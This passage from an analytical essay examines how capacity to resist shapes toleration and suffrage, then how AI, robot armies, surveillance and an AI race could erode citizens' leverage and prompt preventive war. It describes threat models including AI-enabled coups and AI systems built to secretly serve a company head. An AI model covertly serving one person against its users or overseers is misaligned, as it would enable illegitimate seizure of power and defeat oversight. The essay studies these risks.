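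Mississippi adopted a new constitution in 1890 that required voters to pay a poll tax and to read or explain a passage of the constitution to an official. By 1908 every former Confederate state had adopted a poll tax, a literacy test or something similar. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

Planters depended on Black workers throughout these years, and by withholding their labour the workers could change how they farmed, but they could not keep the vote. After the war, freed people refused to work in gangs as they had under slavery. Many planters had to settle for sharecropping, in which each family farmed a separate plot for part of the crop. Debts to landlords and laws against vagrancy and labour recruiters then made it hard for workers to stop working or leave.

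The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race, remained in the Constitution throughout, but it had little effect in the South once nobody enforced it. That fits the theory. But the federal government still had the power to enforce it. The North was still richer and more populous than the white South and chose not to act, so Black voters lost their protection because northern opinion changed. Most white southerners had never accepted Black suffrage and had lived with it for only ten years, under an army, so their conduct is poor evidence of what a majority would do if it had come to believe in toleration.

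Federal enforcement returned with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and Black voter registration in Mississippi rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent in two years. Black southerners still could not have won an armed conflict. But millions had moved to northern cities, where they could vote, and boycotts and marches in the South had made the old system harder to maintain. The marches also changed what many white Americans thought was right, so the episode doesn't show how much either pressure or persuasion would have achieved alone.

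### Does the threat of revolution win the vote?

Rulers also grant rights, sometimes to people they have long excluded, and several economists and political scientists have tested whether they do it out of fear. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, start from the fact that crowds are hard to keep together, so citizens who can threaten a revolution this year probably can't next year. The elite can offer them money now but has no reason to keep paying once they have gone home. Extending the vote makes the elite's promise believable because the elite gives up control over whether to keep paying.

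Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of ten, and the rich pay them at most 1 unit in such a year and nothing in other years. At the discount used for the coin toss, a payment now and in every future year of threat is worth 1.9 in total. If a revolution is worth 4 to the poor, they revolt. They would accept a vote that brings them 0.5 every year, because that is worth 5. But if they can threaten a revolution every other year, the payments could be worth up to 5.5, and the rich can buy peace without giving up power. In this model, the poor get the vote when they can threaten a revolution too rarely for the payments to be worth as much as revolting.

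The vote then has to outlast the threat that produced it. Acemoglu and Robinson think it often does, because people use it to build parties and unions that they will fight to keep, which gives them a new capacity to resist. In the American South, white paramilitaries attacked such organisations before they could become established. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, add that very unequal countries may swing between democracy and dictatorship, because the rich there have more to gain from a coup.

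Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is a test case. Under the old rules, at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the Swing riots, which began in August 1830, farm labourers had attacked threshing machines and burned crops. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then looked at the 1831 election, which was in effect a referendum on reform, with the Whigs and Radicals in favour and most Tories against.

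They found that each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how the constituency had voted before. The share was 5.2 points higher in constituencies with at least 12 riots nearby than in those with at most one. Overall, the Whig share of seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831.

Riots might have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform. To address this, Aidt and Franck relied on the riots' spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent. When they estimated the effect using each constituency's travelling distance from Sevenoaks, it was about five times as large. The riots also failed to predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. The larger estimate is less secure, because distance from Sevenoaks predicted the number of riots only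 weakly once they allowed for latitude and longitude.

The act did not give the vote to the farm labourers who had frightened existing voters. It raised the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population, mainly by admitting men with some property. If fear drove the reform, the reform worked by winning over the middle classes, without whom the poor had less chance of overthrowing those in power.

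Members of Parliament may have had other motives. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part, and that some members stood to gain politically. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but violence in the countryside did not. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues nevertheless found that credible threats of revolution systematically brought reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

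In Russia, more peasant unrest brought peasants less representation. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created elected local councils that could raise taxes, and his officials fixed the number of peasant seats in each of 365 districts. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, compared these numbers with how often peasant unrest had occurred in each district between 1851 and 1863. In a simple comparison, the peasants' share of seats was about one percentage point lower in restive districts than in quiet ones. Because the records of unrest are unreliable, Dower and colleagues also predicted unrest from how common serfdom had been. Using this method, they estimated that peasants got 48.3 per cent of the seats in a fairly quiet district and 38.5 per cent in a fairly restive one. In one turbulent district, the authorities gave the landowning gentry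 more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this result, since peasants who are often able to revolt should get concessions instead of council seats. But Dower and colleagues could not find the concessions. If the model were right, unrest should have increased spending on peasants most in districts that got no council. Data on new village schools from 1860 to 1880 show the opposite.

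Perhaps the officials did not want to give tax money and a legal place to organise to people they already feared. The army could put down peasant riots, so the peasants, much like the armed Protestants of Languedoc, could alarm the state without endangering it. In the two-group model, a group with more capacity to resist always gets better terms. The Russian result suggests that this fails when the terms would make the weaker side stronger later.

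### Soldiers, guns and votes

Governments that fear foreign armies need their own people to fight. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that rulers gave ordinary men the vote in return for military service, and notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. The British act of 1918 looks like such a bargain. It gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19, and barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years. When a war requires millions of soldiers, people can resist without rebelling, by refusing to serve or serving badly.

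The bargain of votes for military service is not universal. The Netherlands and Sweden gave more people the vote during or just after the First World War although both had stayed neutral, perhaps because their leaders feared that revolution would spread from Russia and Germany. More than 350,000 Black Americans served in the same war, and the southern states still kept them from voting. The government could conscript them and punish refusal, so it did not have to offer them the vote in return for their service.

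Privately owned guns seem to matter much less than military service. Von Knebel finds little correlation between how heavily armed a country's people are and whether it is a democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Von Knebel infers that elites' fear of their own people probably did not drive the rise of democracy. That conclusion is too strong, because people can also hurt a government without guns, as the strikers who defeated Kapp in Berlin did.

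### Restraint when the other side looked defenceless

Between 1945 and August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. At first this seems to show a side with a decisive advantage holding back.

The advantage was smaller than it looks. The United States had about 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe, so the Soviet Union could in effect threaten America's allies to deter an attack.

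American leaders had moral objections too. President Harry Truman told officials in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack because it probably would not bring surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant.

The mid-1950s were a harder test, since the United States could by then do the Soviet Union far more damage than it would suffer in return. President Dwight Eisenhower's government again rejected preventive war in 1954. But an attack would still have exposed Europe to retaliation and left the winner with a ruined continent to govern. Because these dangers and burdens remained, the case can't show whether principle alone would have been enough to prevent an attack.

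Small religious minorities in rich democracies are closer to defenceless. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse to salute flags or fight in wars. In 1940 the US Supreme Court allowed schools to expel their children for not saluting, and mobs attacked Witnesses in hundreds of towns. Three years later, during the Second World War, the court reversed its decision, although the Witnesses had gained no power to hurt anyone. In 1944 the same nine judges upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast. Both groups were small, unarmed and unpopular, so power to resist does not explain why the court protected only one of them.

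Hidden costs might explain the difference. A rule that lets schools punish one faith could later be used against others, so Baptists and Catholics had some reason to want the Witnesses protected. But few other Americans expected the government to remove them from their own homes because of their ancestry. Lewis and Weingast would both predict that a group so easily singled out would get less help.

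This explanation works less well for the Amish, a Christian group who live apart and avoid lawsuits. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A Lutheran minister had organised their legal defence. He may have worried about what a defeat would mean for his own church, but a simpler explanation is that he thought the state was treating the Amish unjustly.

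Women won the vote in most countries without threatening a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that their theory probably describes women's suffrage less well than men's. They attribute women's suffrage to the change in gender roles as women entered the workforce. Some British suffragettes burned buildings and planted bombs before 1914, but they could not have overthrown the government.

Switzerland is an unusually clear case because male voters decided by referendum whether women could vote in national elections. In 1959, 67 per cent voted against, and in 1971, 66 per cent voted in favour. Swiss women had not gained any new means of coercion in between. Refusing them had become more embarrassing, since almost every other European country had given women the vote and the Swiss government wanted to join the European Convention on Human Rights. Women could also make life uncomfortable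 for husbands and sons who voted no, which resembles Hume's suggestion that women gained their rights by dividing men. But embarrassment and disapproval put pressure only on men who care what others think of them, so this hidden pressure depends on norms. The men of one small canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, kept excluding women from local votes until the federal court overruled them in 1990.

### Telling power from principle

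An appeal to hidden drawbacks can make the theory impossible to refute, because anyone can imagine a drawback that would explain any act of restraint. The explanation is more convincing when the people who held back worried about the drawback at the time. Louis XIV said in his edict of 1685 that foreign wars had kept his father from acting, and Harmon's committee wrote down its doubts about defeating the Soviet army. There is much less evidence that fear of retaliation influenced the Supreme Court in 1943 or Swiss men in 1971.

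In France and the American South, the stronger side's wishes seem to have changed less than its opportunities. Louis turned to force once his foreign wars had ended, and southern states finished disfranchising Black voters once Congress had stopped threatening to intervene. In the Swiss referendums, by contrast, opinion changed while the balance of force stayed the same. Power therefore seems to explain fairly well when an intolerant majority will act, but not why some majorities stop being intolerant.

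A decisive test would need a majority that sincerely believed in toleration, still objected to some minority's way of life, and could suppress that minority for several generations without loss to itself. French Catholics and white southerners mostly did not believe in toleration. Many people in rich democracies do, but courts, elections and independent organisations also deter persecution there. Przeworski found that rich democracies last longer, but this may be because their citizens value democracy more or because they have more to lose by fighting. None of these cases shows how long sincere toleration would survive if a majority could suppress a minority without loss to itself.

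## What would AI do to people's capacity to resist?

In an open-access order, most of the public's capacity to resist comes from being needed. Kapp's coup in Berlin failed because he had nobody to replace the people who refused to work for him. AI could replace such people. It could also help a government find those who organise refusals, although some of the same technology might help the organisers.

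In the two-group model, the largest share of the stock that citizens can safely hold is their chance of winning a fight plus the share their rulers would lose by fighting. Suppose the rulers would win four times out of five, and would win more often if some soldiers weren't likely to refuse to fire. By suppressing the public, the rulers would lose 0.25 of the stock in production and taxes, 0.10 because government offices stop working, and 0.05 in damage from the fighting. Citizens can therefore safely hold 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 of the stock. The table shows what happens as machines take over one kind of work after another.

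| Change, added to those above it | Rulers' chance of winning | Rulers' losses | Most that citizens can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Machines replace soldiers | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Machines replace officials | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Machines replace most workers | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

These figures assume that citizens always resist together. If they do so only with probability r, and rulers who meet no resistance take everything and lose nothing, an attack gives the rulers 1 − r[(1 − p) + cA] on average. Citizens can then hold only r times the amounts in the table. Surveillance that cut r to one third would reduce the first row's 0.60 to 0.20, even though the rulers still needed every soldier, official and worker.

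### Soldiers who can refuse

People plotting a coup have to persuade soldiers to join them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that military AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country without persuading anyone. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even an officer who wanted to join a coup would have to worry that his comrades wouldn't. With obedient robots, plotters would not need to win over soldiers or change what soldiers expect of each other.

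This could happen without deception. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first if they conflict. Alternatively, the head of an AI company could have its systems built to secretly serve him, and an army might later buy them without detecting this. A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain military power nobody else could match. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening, so an army might become dangerous long before it was fully automated.

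Dictators usually fall to their own colleagues, as Bidner, Francois and Trebbi pointed out. Forethought expects AI to weaken this check too, because a successful plotter could later replace his supporters, including his closest allies. The elite, like everyone else, would then lose its capacity to resist.

The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. Davidson and his co-authors considered this far beyond the systems of April 2025 but plausible within five or ten years. They also expect strong pressure to make military AI obey the law as well as its commanders. A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect the public better than a frightened conscript. But the military AI of 2025 only followed instructions, and human operators had to judge whether those instructions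 were legal. Commanders may not want a machine to make that judgement, especially in a crisis.

Armies have begun to automate work that exposes soldiers to fire. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives official figures of 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. As early as February, Livingstone reported in *'We don't have infantry'* (2026) that machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line. Attacks are harder to automate. When Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian lines, Russian drones stopped them (Axe, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026).

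Ukraine uses these robots to defend itself against a larger country, so automation doesn't always favour the stronger side. But it reduces how many willing soldiers a government needs. When rulers needed soldiers, ordinary people could withhold their service, and some rulers gave men the vote in return for it. Von Knebel expects drones to make such a bargain unnecessary, although he doesn't think they will replace all military personnel soon.

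The United States is preparing to put its drone forces under a single headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the new command to begin operating. Creating it requires legislation, and the memo gave staff until the end of December to confer with Congress about the command's powers. If Congress does not legislate, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

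The command's stated mission is to fight wars, but its design also affects political control of the military at home. If Congress must approve the command's budget and powers, much as Parliament approved the English navy's funding, a president can't turn it into a private force without help. The memo also told the armed services to create career fields for robotics. Those specialists will be able to refuse orders, but if each runs many machines, a would-be ruler will have fewer people to win over.

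### Officials, workers and taxpayers

A government can stop depending on the public without anyone plotting a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people fairly well partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and keep order. This dependence may matter more than elections, though elections are the more visible means of control. If AI takes over the work, governments will depend less on the public even where elections continue.

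No one has to intend this result. A ministry that automates its paperwork saves money, and a company that replaces staff with AI can undercut its rivals. An army that refuses to automate may lose to one that does. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors that automate to displace those that refuse. Each choice may look sensible by itself, and citizens may at first get faster services and less petty corruption.

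People can become richer while losing the leverage they get from paying taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 of it from workers. If half the workers stop paying, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose automation brings in 150 from AI companies while the tax from workers falls to 30. The same tax strike costs the government 15 out of 180, or about 8 per cent. The government can afford better schools and pensions for its workers, but has less reason to fear that they will stop paying.

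Strikes lose force when employers can replace strikers with software. A future coup leader in Kapp's position might use machines to write orders and move money without officials' help. Besides supplying labour, officials decide how to apply rules and sometimes refuse to apply them. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers may find AI attractive partly because, if they can control it, it won't build its own power base or challenge them out of conviction.

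Automated lawmaking could also make it harder for citizens to notice an abuse. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could produce laws too complicated for people to understand without AI help. Hadfield and Weingast's theory requires citizens to treat a government's breach of the law as a signal to protest together, which they can't do if they can't tell whether the government has broken the law.

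Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue tax their people lightly and can use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a warning of what AI revenue could do. Von Knebel adds that rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers might still provide basic services to stay popular, as Gulf monarchies do. The public would be comfortable only as long as the rulers chose to keep providing for them, but he thinks such governments could be among the most stable autocracies.

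The comparison does not show that new revenue destroys an established democracy. Norway was a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. But its government still needs citizens to work and pay taxes, so Norway has never faced the conditions that Kulveit and his colleagues describe.

The kind of wealth may matter as well as the amount. In research that von Knebel reviews, wealthy people accept democracy more easily when they can move their money abroad, because voters then can't tax it very heavily. If future wealth consists largely of data centres and their power plants, which are hard to move, as oil wells are, the owners may have more to fear from voters and more reason to want a government that ignores them.

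Two things could slow the loss of leverage. First, people may keep doing a few tasks long after machines take over the rest. If machines do nine-tenths of the work of running a power grid but the grid still needs its remaining technicians, a strike by those technicians would do as much damage as a strike by the whole workforce once did. But because there are fewer of them, they are easier to bribe, threaten or replace. Second, a government that stops depending on millions of taxpayers may come to depend on the few companies that supply its AI. Those companies could then restrain the government, but the public would benefit only if the companies needed the public or chose to protect it.

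### Crowds and their organisers

A large demonstration shows citizens that others will join them against a ruler, but organisers have to arrange it before the police identify them. AI can help the police search communications before a demonstration and identify people afterwards, which lowers r in the model.

The best statistical evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The paper used variation in the weather, which affects whether people protest, to help separate the technology's effect from other causes. The companies that won the contracts later developed more products and became more likely to export them. These results come from the 2010s, when the software was much less capable, and from a state that already controlled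 the press and the courts.

A more recent example comes from India, which has competitive elections. In June and July 2026, tens of thousands of students demonstrated in Delhi for weeks, at first over a leaked medical entrance exam. Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, describe drones overhead, a permanent surveillance tower, and a police van that compared protesters' faces with police databases in real time. A student told them that police at metro stations had picked out protesters by their bags or masks. The police also used tear gas and pellet guns. The protests continued despite the surveillance and force.

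By October the police were acting earlier. Sinha (2026) reports in *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India's Preemptive Policing Crackdown* that they detained over 5,000 people around a demonstration planned for 10 October and sent others targeted warnings. They stopped the main organisers at home, at transport hubs and at airports before the event began. In July they had relied on cutting off mobile networks for everyone and tracking down the direct phone-to-phone networks that protesters used instead. Sinha believes the police had learned to use surveillance to prevent a protest rather than react to one.

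It is hard to say how much AI contributed. Detaining thousands of people takes thousands of police hours, and the authorities also closed train stations, which doesn't require software. AI seems to have helped human police choose whom to stop, so the police could still have defeated the operation by refusing to act. Surveillance also doesn't always save a government. Inzamam and Kar note that youth protests brought down governments in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal between 2022 and 2025.

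Courts and legislatures can also limit these tools. India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, but Kava and Karunakaran, in *Explained*, describe a case before the Delhi High Court that challenges its use at protests. Writing for a civil liberties group, Epstein (2026) says in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* that federal agents can use commercially collected location data to track people at protests, and he wants US states to restrict its sale and use. Such limits work only while governments obey courts and legislatures, and governments obey partly because the public can still organise.

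Surveillance also changes how useful elections are to a ruler. In Przeworski's account, rulers learn from elections how many people would resist. According to von Knebel, poor information has been one of autocracy's main weaknesses, and AI may correct it. A ruler who can already estimate public anger in every district learns less from a vote, but citizens still learn a great deal because they can't see the ruler's estimates.

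### Can machines hold a country?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay posted online in 2026, draws on a familiar history of weapons in which armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies and gunpowder later favoured states that could field large numbers of ordinary men. If drones now beat riflemen and robots carry out orders that soldiers would refuse, a government's strength may no longer depend on its popularity. Przeworski's caveat about technical war points toward the same conclusion. The opposing case, raised repeatedly in the comments on the essay, begins with the difference between defeating people and ruling them.

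But as one commenter objected, longbows, pikes and guns had been challenging cavalry since about 1200 and had convincingly ended its dominance by 1500, without democracy following. English longbowmen defeated French knights at Agincourt in 1415, for example, but England didn't have universal male suffrage until about five centuries later.

Another commenter thought the essay had the mechanism backwards, and that soldiers win political rights when they are skilled and hard to replace, as the heavy infantry of Athens were, while a mass of untrained peasants wins nothing. A third added that Athens needed trained rowers for its warships, which gave poorer citizens some power too. This version fits the account from vulnerability better, because it depends on who can withhold something rulers need. It also leaves the effect of AI open, since power could go to thousands of young engineers who fly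 cheap drones or to a few executives who control the most capable models.

The main dispute was about occupation. A commenter argued that armies can already win wars easily enough, but holding a hostile country afterwards costs more than it brings in. A modern economy produces little for a government that people regard as illegitimate, and identifying dissenters doesn't make killing them profitable. The same reasoning applies at home, where a government that shoots protesters may end up occupying its own cities. The commenter guessed that governments lose such struggles 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

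In the model, those odds alone would protect only 0.05 to 0.20 of the stock. The rest of the protection must come from lost production, as in the first two rows of the table. A defender of the essay argued that rulers with enough robots need only secure the mines and factories that make more robots, and can ignore what everyone else thinks. The critic replied that no practical number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population, unless the rulers were willing to kill or drive out nearly everyone nearby.

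Another participant noticed that the two sides disagree mainly about that condition. Many past rulers were willing to order mass killing, but they needed soldiers to carry it out, and killing widely destroyed their own workforce and tax base. Robots would remove the need for willing killers, and automation would reduce the rulers' economic losses. The critic's argument is therefore strong for a government that still wants a working human economy and much weaker for one that doesn't.

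One of several comments comparing recent wars argued that Russia in Ukraine and Israel in Iran wanted to destroy their enemies' military strength, which doesn't require an occupation. The critic replied that Russia had tried to replace Ukraine's government in 2022 and failed, and that bombing alone can weaken a state without changing who rules it. The critic's point about bombing matters more for toleration within a country, because a ruler who wants taxes, obedience or religious conformity from his subjects can't get them by destroying military targets.

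### Weapons and tools for the weak

AI could also increase the damage that weak groups can do. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside governments within about two decades. If that happened, governments might again have to make concessions to people they could not safely suppress. But he points out that the weapons would also reach terrorists and criminals, so the result might be the violence that North and colleagues expected.

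*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* also concedes that even where governments can ignore mass protests, a lone hacker or saboteur may still be able to disrupt large systems, and that a highly automated state has more such systems.

Disruption wins toleration only if it stops when the government behaves well. A union can call off a strike once it has a deal, but nobody can promise that thousands of independent saboteurs will stop their attacks, so a government gains little by offering terms and may do better to tighten its surveillance. The armed Protestants of Languedoc and the restive Russian peasants frightened their rulers and got harsher treatment. Cheap weapons would help a minority more if it could control how its members used them.

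Widely available AI could protect people without giving them weapons. Forethought accepts that if everyone had access to the most capable systems, rival groups could keep one another in check and a small faction would struggle to take over. Models that anyone can download and run would help spread that access. But Forethought expects companies and governments to withhold their best military and hacking systems, partly for good safety reasons. If AI also speeds up its own development, a public model a few months behind could be much weaker than a private one.

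Citizens could raise r by using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The farmer in Fearon's model couldn't tell whether the government had robbed only him, but if ten thousand farmers let their agents compare payments, they could discover within a day that it had robbed all of them. Agents could also explain a law that nobody has time to read, translate between groups that share no language, and do much of the routine work that once required a paid union staff.

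It would do so only if the farmers could trust their agents. A company that runs millions of them on its own computers knows what their users are planning, and a government can demand its records or order it to block certain requests. Software on a farmer's own machine would be harder to control, but in July the Delhi police targeted even the phone-to-phone networks, which had no central operator. To coordinate, people also have to believe that others who share their grievance will risk a job or a beating, and thousands of messages written by software may persuade them less than seeing a crowded square would.

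### Evidence that could separate the two views

Both sides make claims that events could test. The table gives examples for each source of capacity.

| Source of capacity | Evidence that AI is removing it | Evidence that it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Armed machines carry out an order that troops have refused | Operators refuse, and the machines stop |
| Officials | A government keeps working after its staff walk out | A small group of staff can still halt it |
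| Workers and taxpayers | A general strike barely affects output or revenue | Governments make concessions to highly automated industries' remaining workers |
| Crowds | Protests win fewer concessions where governments buy more AI | Governments with advanced surveillance keep falling to protests |
| Organisers | Police regularly stop campaigns before they become public | AI tools help campaigns grow faster than police can track them |

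Wars will also provide evidence. If a small force with many robots pacifies a hostile region and gets its economy working again, the argument about legitimacy will look much weaker. If armies with many drones win battles but still need large numbers of riflemen to keep order afterwards, the argument will have passed its hardest test so far.

As of late 2026, the evidence is strongest for organisers, because the Chinese study measured an effect and the Delhi police appear to have changed their methods within three months. In Ukraine, machines have taken over part of an army's work, but that doesn't show they can police a population. The evidence is weakest for officials and workers, since no government has yet faced a general strike with machines able to do most of the strikers' jobs. The next time people defeat a would-be ruler by refusing to work, as they did in Berlin, they will show that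 he still needed them, and he may respond by automating their jobs.

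## What happens when one side gains, or is about to gain, a decisive advantage?

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that one party could suppress all the others while losing little itself. If AI replaced enough soldiers, officials and workers, whoever controlled it might have such a lead over everyone else in a country, and the first state to develop it might have one over other states. Whether the weaker side was suppressed would then depend on what the stronger side chose to do. Fighting could also start before anyone has such a lead, because a group that expects to be defenceless next year may fight while it still can, even if its rival has no wish to destroy it.

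### Once the advantage has arrived

If A gains a decisive advantage, B has almost no chance of winning a fight and almost no way to inflict serious losses on A, so in the two-group model almost nothing B holds is secure. A can then suppress B by force or live in peace with B on terms that A sets and can change at will, which is permission toleration. The model doesn't determine which A will choose, but it shows that B could not make A regret suppression.

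A's choice depends partly on what suppression still costs. Policing a hostile population takes resources even when the outcome is certain. But leaving a group alone can be expensive too, if A has to guard against it. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a state may attack a rival it could safely deter, because deterring it forever would cost more than one war. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the endless burden of deterring the Soviet Union might drive America to war or dictatorship. Suppose A spends 0.03 a year guarding against B, for a total of 0.3 at the discount used earlier. If suppressing B permanently costs 0.2, A saves by doing it, even if B has nothing that A wants. Cheap surveillance could therefore protect a harmless minority by making it less expensive to watch than to suppress.

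A's choice also depends on what it wants. A ruler gains nothing by closing a minority's churches if the goal is income, or by taxing the minority if the goal is for everyone to share one faith.

The weak may also have something left to trade. The lord who left his tenants half the harvest needed them to grow it. If machines could farm the land without them, he would lose this reason for restraint. The tenants could then withhold only what machines can't supply and force can't extract, such as sincere admiration or friendship. Some rulers would care about losing these, but others would be satisfied with a convincing pretense.

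### Why the weaker side may strike first

The two evenly matched parties in the coin-toss example share a stock that pays 1 a year and is worth 10 in all. Each expects 3 from a war, after subtracting 2 for damage. Suppose both now learn that from next year one of them, A, will be as strong as the party with the modern army was, with a 0.95 chance of winning and only 0.5 in damage. A war would then be worth 9 to A, so A would accept no less than 0.90 a year.

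Fighting now is worth 3 to B. If B waits, it can get at most the whole stock this year and 0.10 a year afterwards, which is worth 1.9 today (1 + 0.9). So B attacks.

With a binding promise, the two sides could split the stock equally this year, and A could then leave B about 0.28 a year. B would get 3 in all, as much as it expects from war, and A would get 7 instead of 3. But next year A could demand 0.90 a year, and nobody could hold it to the 0.72 it had agreed to accept. The same kind of commitment problem stops two political parties from agreeing that one will govern permanently and give the other a share of the proceeds.

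Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. B may understand A's motives perfectly and know that A would also like to avoid a war. In Fearon's example, Americans had reason to fight over Kuwait in 1991 to prevent Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to bargain harder with them, even if they didn't expect Iraq to invade the United States. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's sweeping judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning one fought to stop a rival from growing stronger.

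Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. Fighting follows if the rising side's gain in power from one period to the next is larger than the amount peace would save. In the example, a fight is worth 3 to A now and 9 next year, or 8.1 in today's terms, so A gains 5.1 by waiting. Peace would save only 4, because the stock is worth 10 and the two sides would get 6 between them from a war.

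This war depends on A being able to win with small losses, as well as on its better odds. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.95 but it still lost 2 by fighting, a war next year would be worth only 7.5 to A. B could then keep up to 0.25 a year, and waiting could be worth 3.25 to B, more than it expects from fighting now.

A slower shift would also help. Suppose A's advantage builds over three years while B grows steadily weaker. At best, B would have the whole stock for three years and 0.10 a year after that, worth about 3.4 today. A might not offer those terms, so a slow shift makes peace possible but not certain. Three years' warning of a sudden shift would not help in the same way, because B would still be strong enough to attack in the last year.

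### How this applies to a race for AI

The argument applies most directly to states, which have no government above them to enforce a promise. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Those who want the United States to win this race usually assume the winner could overpower every other military. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and point out that China and Russia could assume the same. A rival might then attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, using hacking or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

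They think a state could race without much risk of such an attack only under one of three conditions. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the state would have less reason to race. The state might hide how close it was to success, but the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that it would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, which would mean a very close race with little time for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because the leader loses its lead if rivals can steal the research, and rivals have more reason to attack if they can't.

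All this depends on the advantage being real, or on rivals believing it is. It would have to remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, which is very hard to do. A government that still expected its submarines to survive a first strike would have much less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centres.

Some people who expect the leader to dominate hope it can offer the losers a deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise China not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules against spreading the technology. The deal is meant to prevent a last-minute attack, but it has the same weakness as A's promise of 0.28 a year. China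 would have to give up its chance to fight in exchange for a promise it could no longer enforce.

A has a strong reason to solve this problem, since a believable deal would bring it 7 and war only 3. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving away part of what makes it stronger, and he thinks this may explain why European states that gained territory used to compensate their rivals. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't always limit their future power this way, as states do when they create demilitarised zones. In the example, A would have to give up enough strength that a fight next year would be worth no more than about 7.8 to it. An AI lead is harder to give up visibly than a province, because it consists partly of software and knowledge that a state could copy in secret.

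The same calculation can lead the stronger side to attack if its lead is temporary. Suppose A is ahead now but expects B to catch up next year. A fight today is worth 9 to A. If A waits, B will be able to get 3 by fighting, so the most A can count on is the whole stock this year and 7 from next year on, worth 7.3 today. A therefore does better to attack now. A side that expected to stay ahead could wait, since it could collect 0.90 or more every year without a fight. A side with a temporary lead might also use threats to stop its rivals' AI programmes. Amadori and colleagues list this among the expected uses of such an advantage.

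### Can the leader show that it would hold back?

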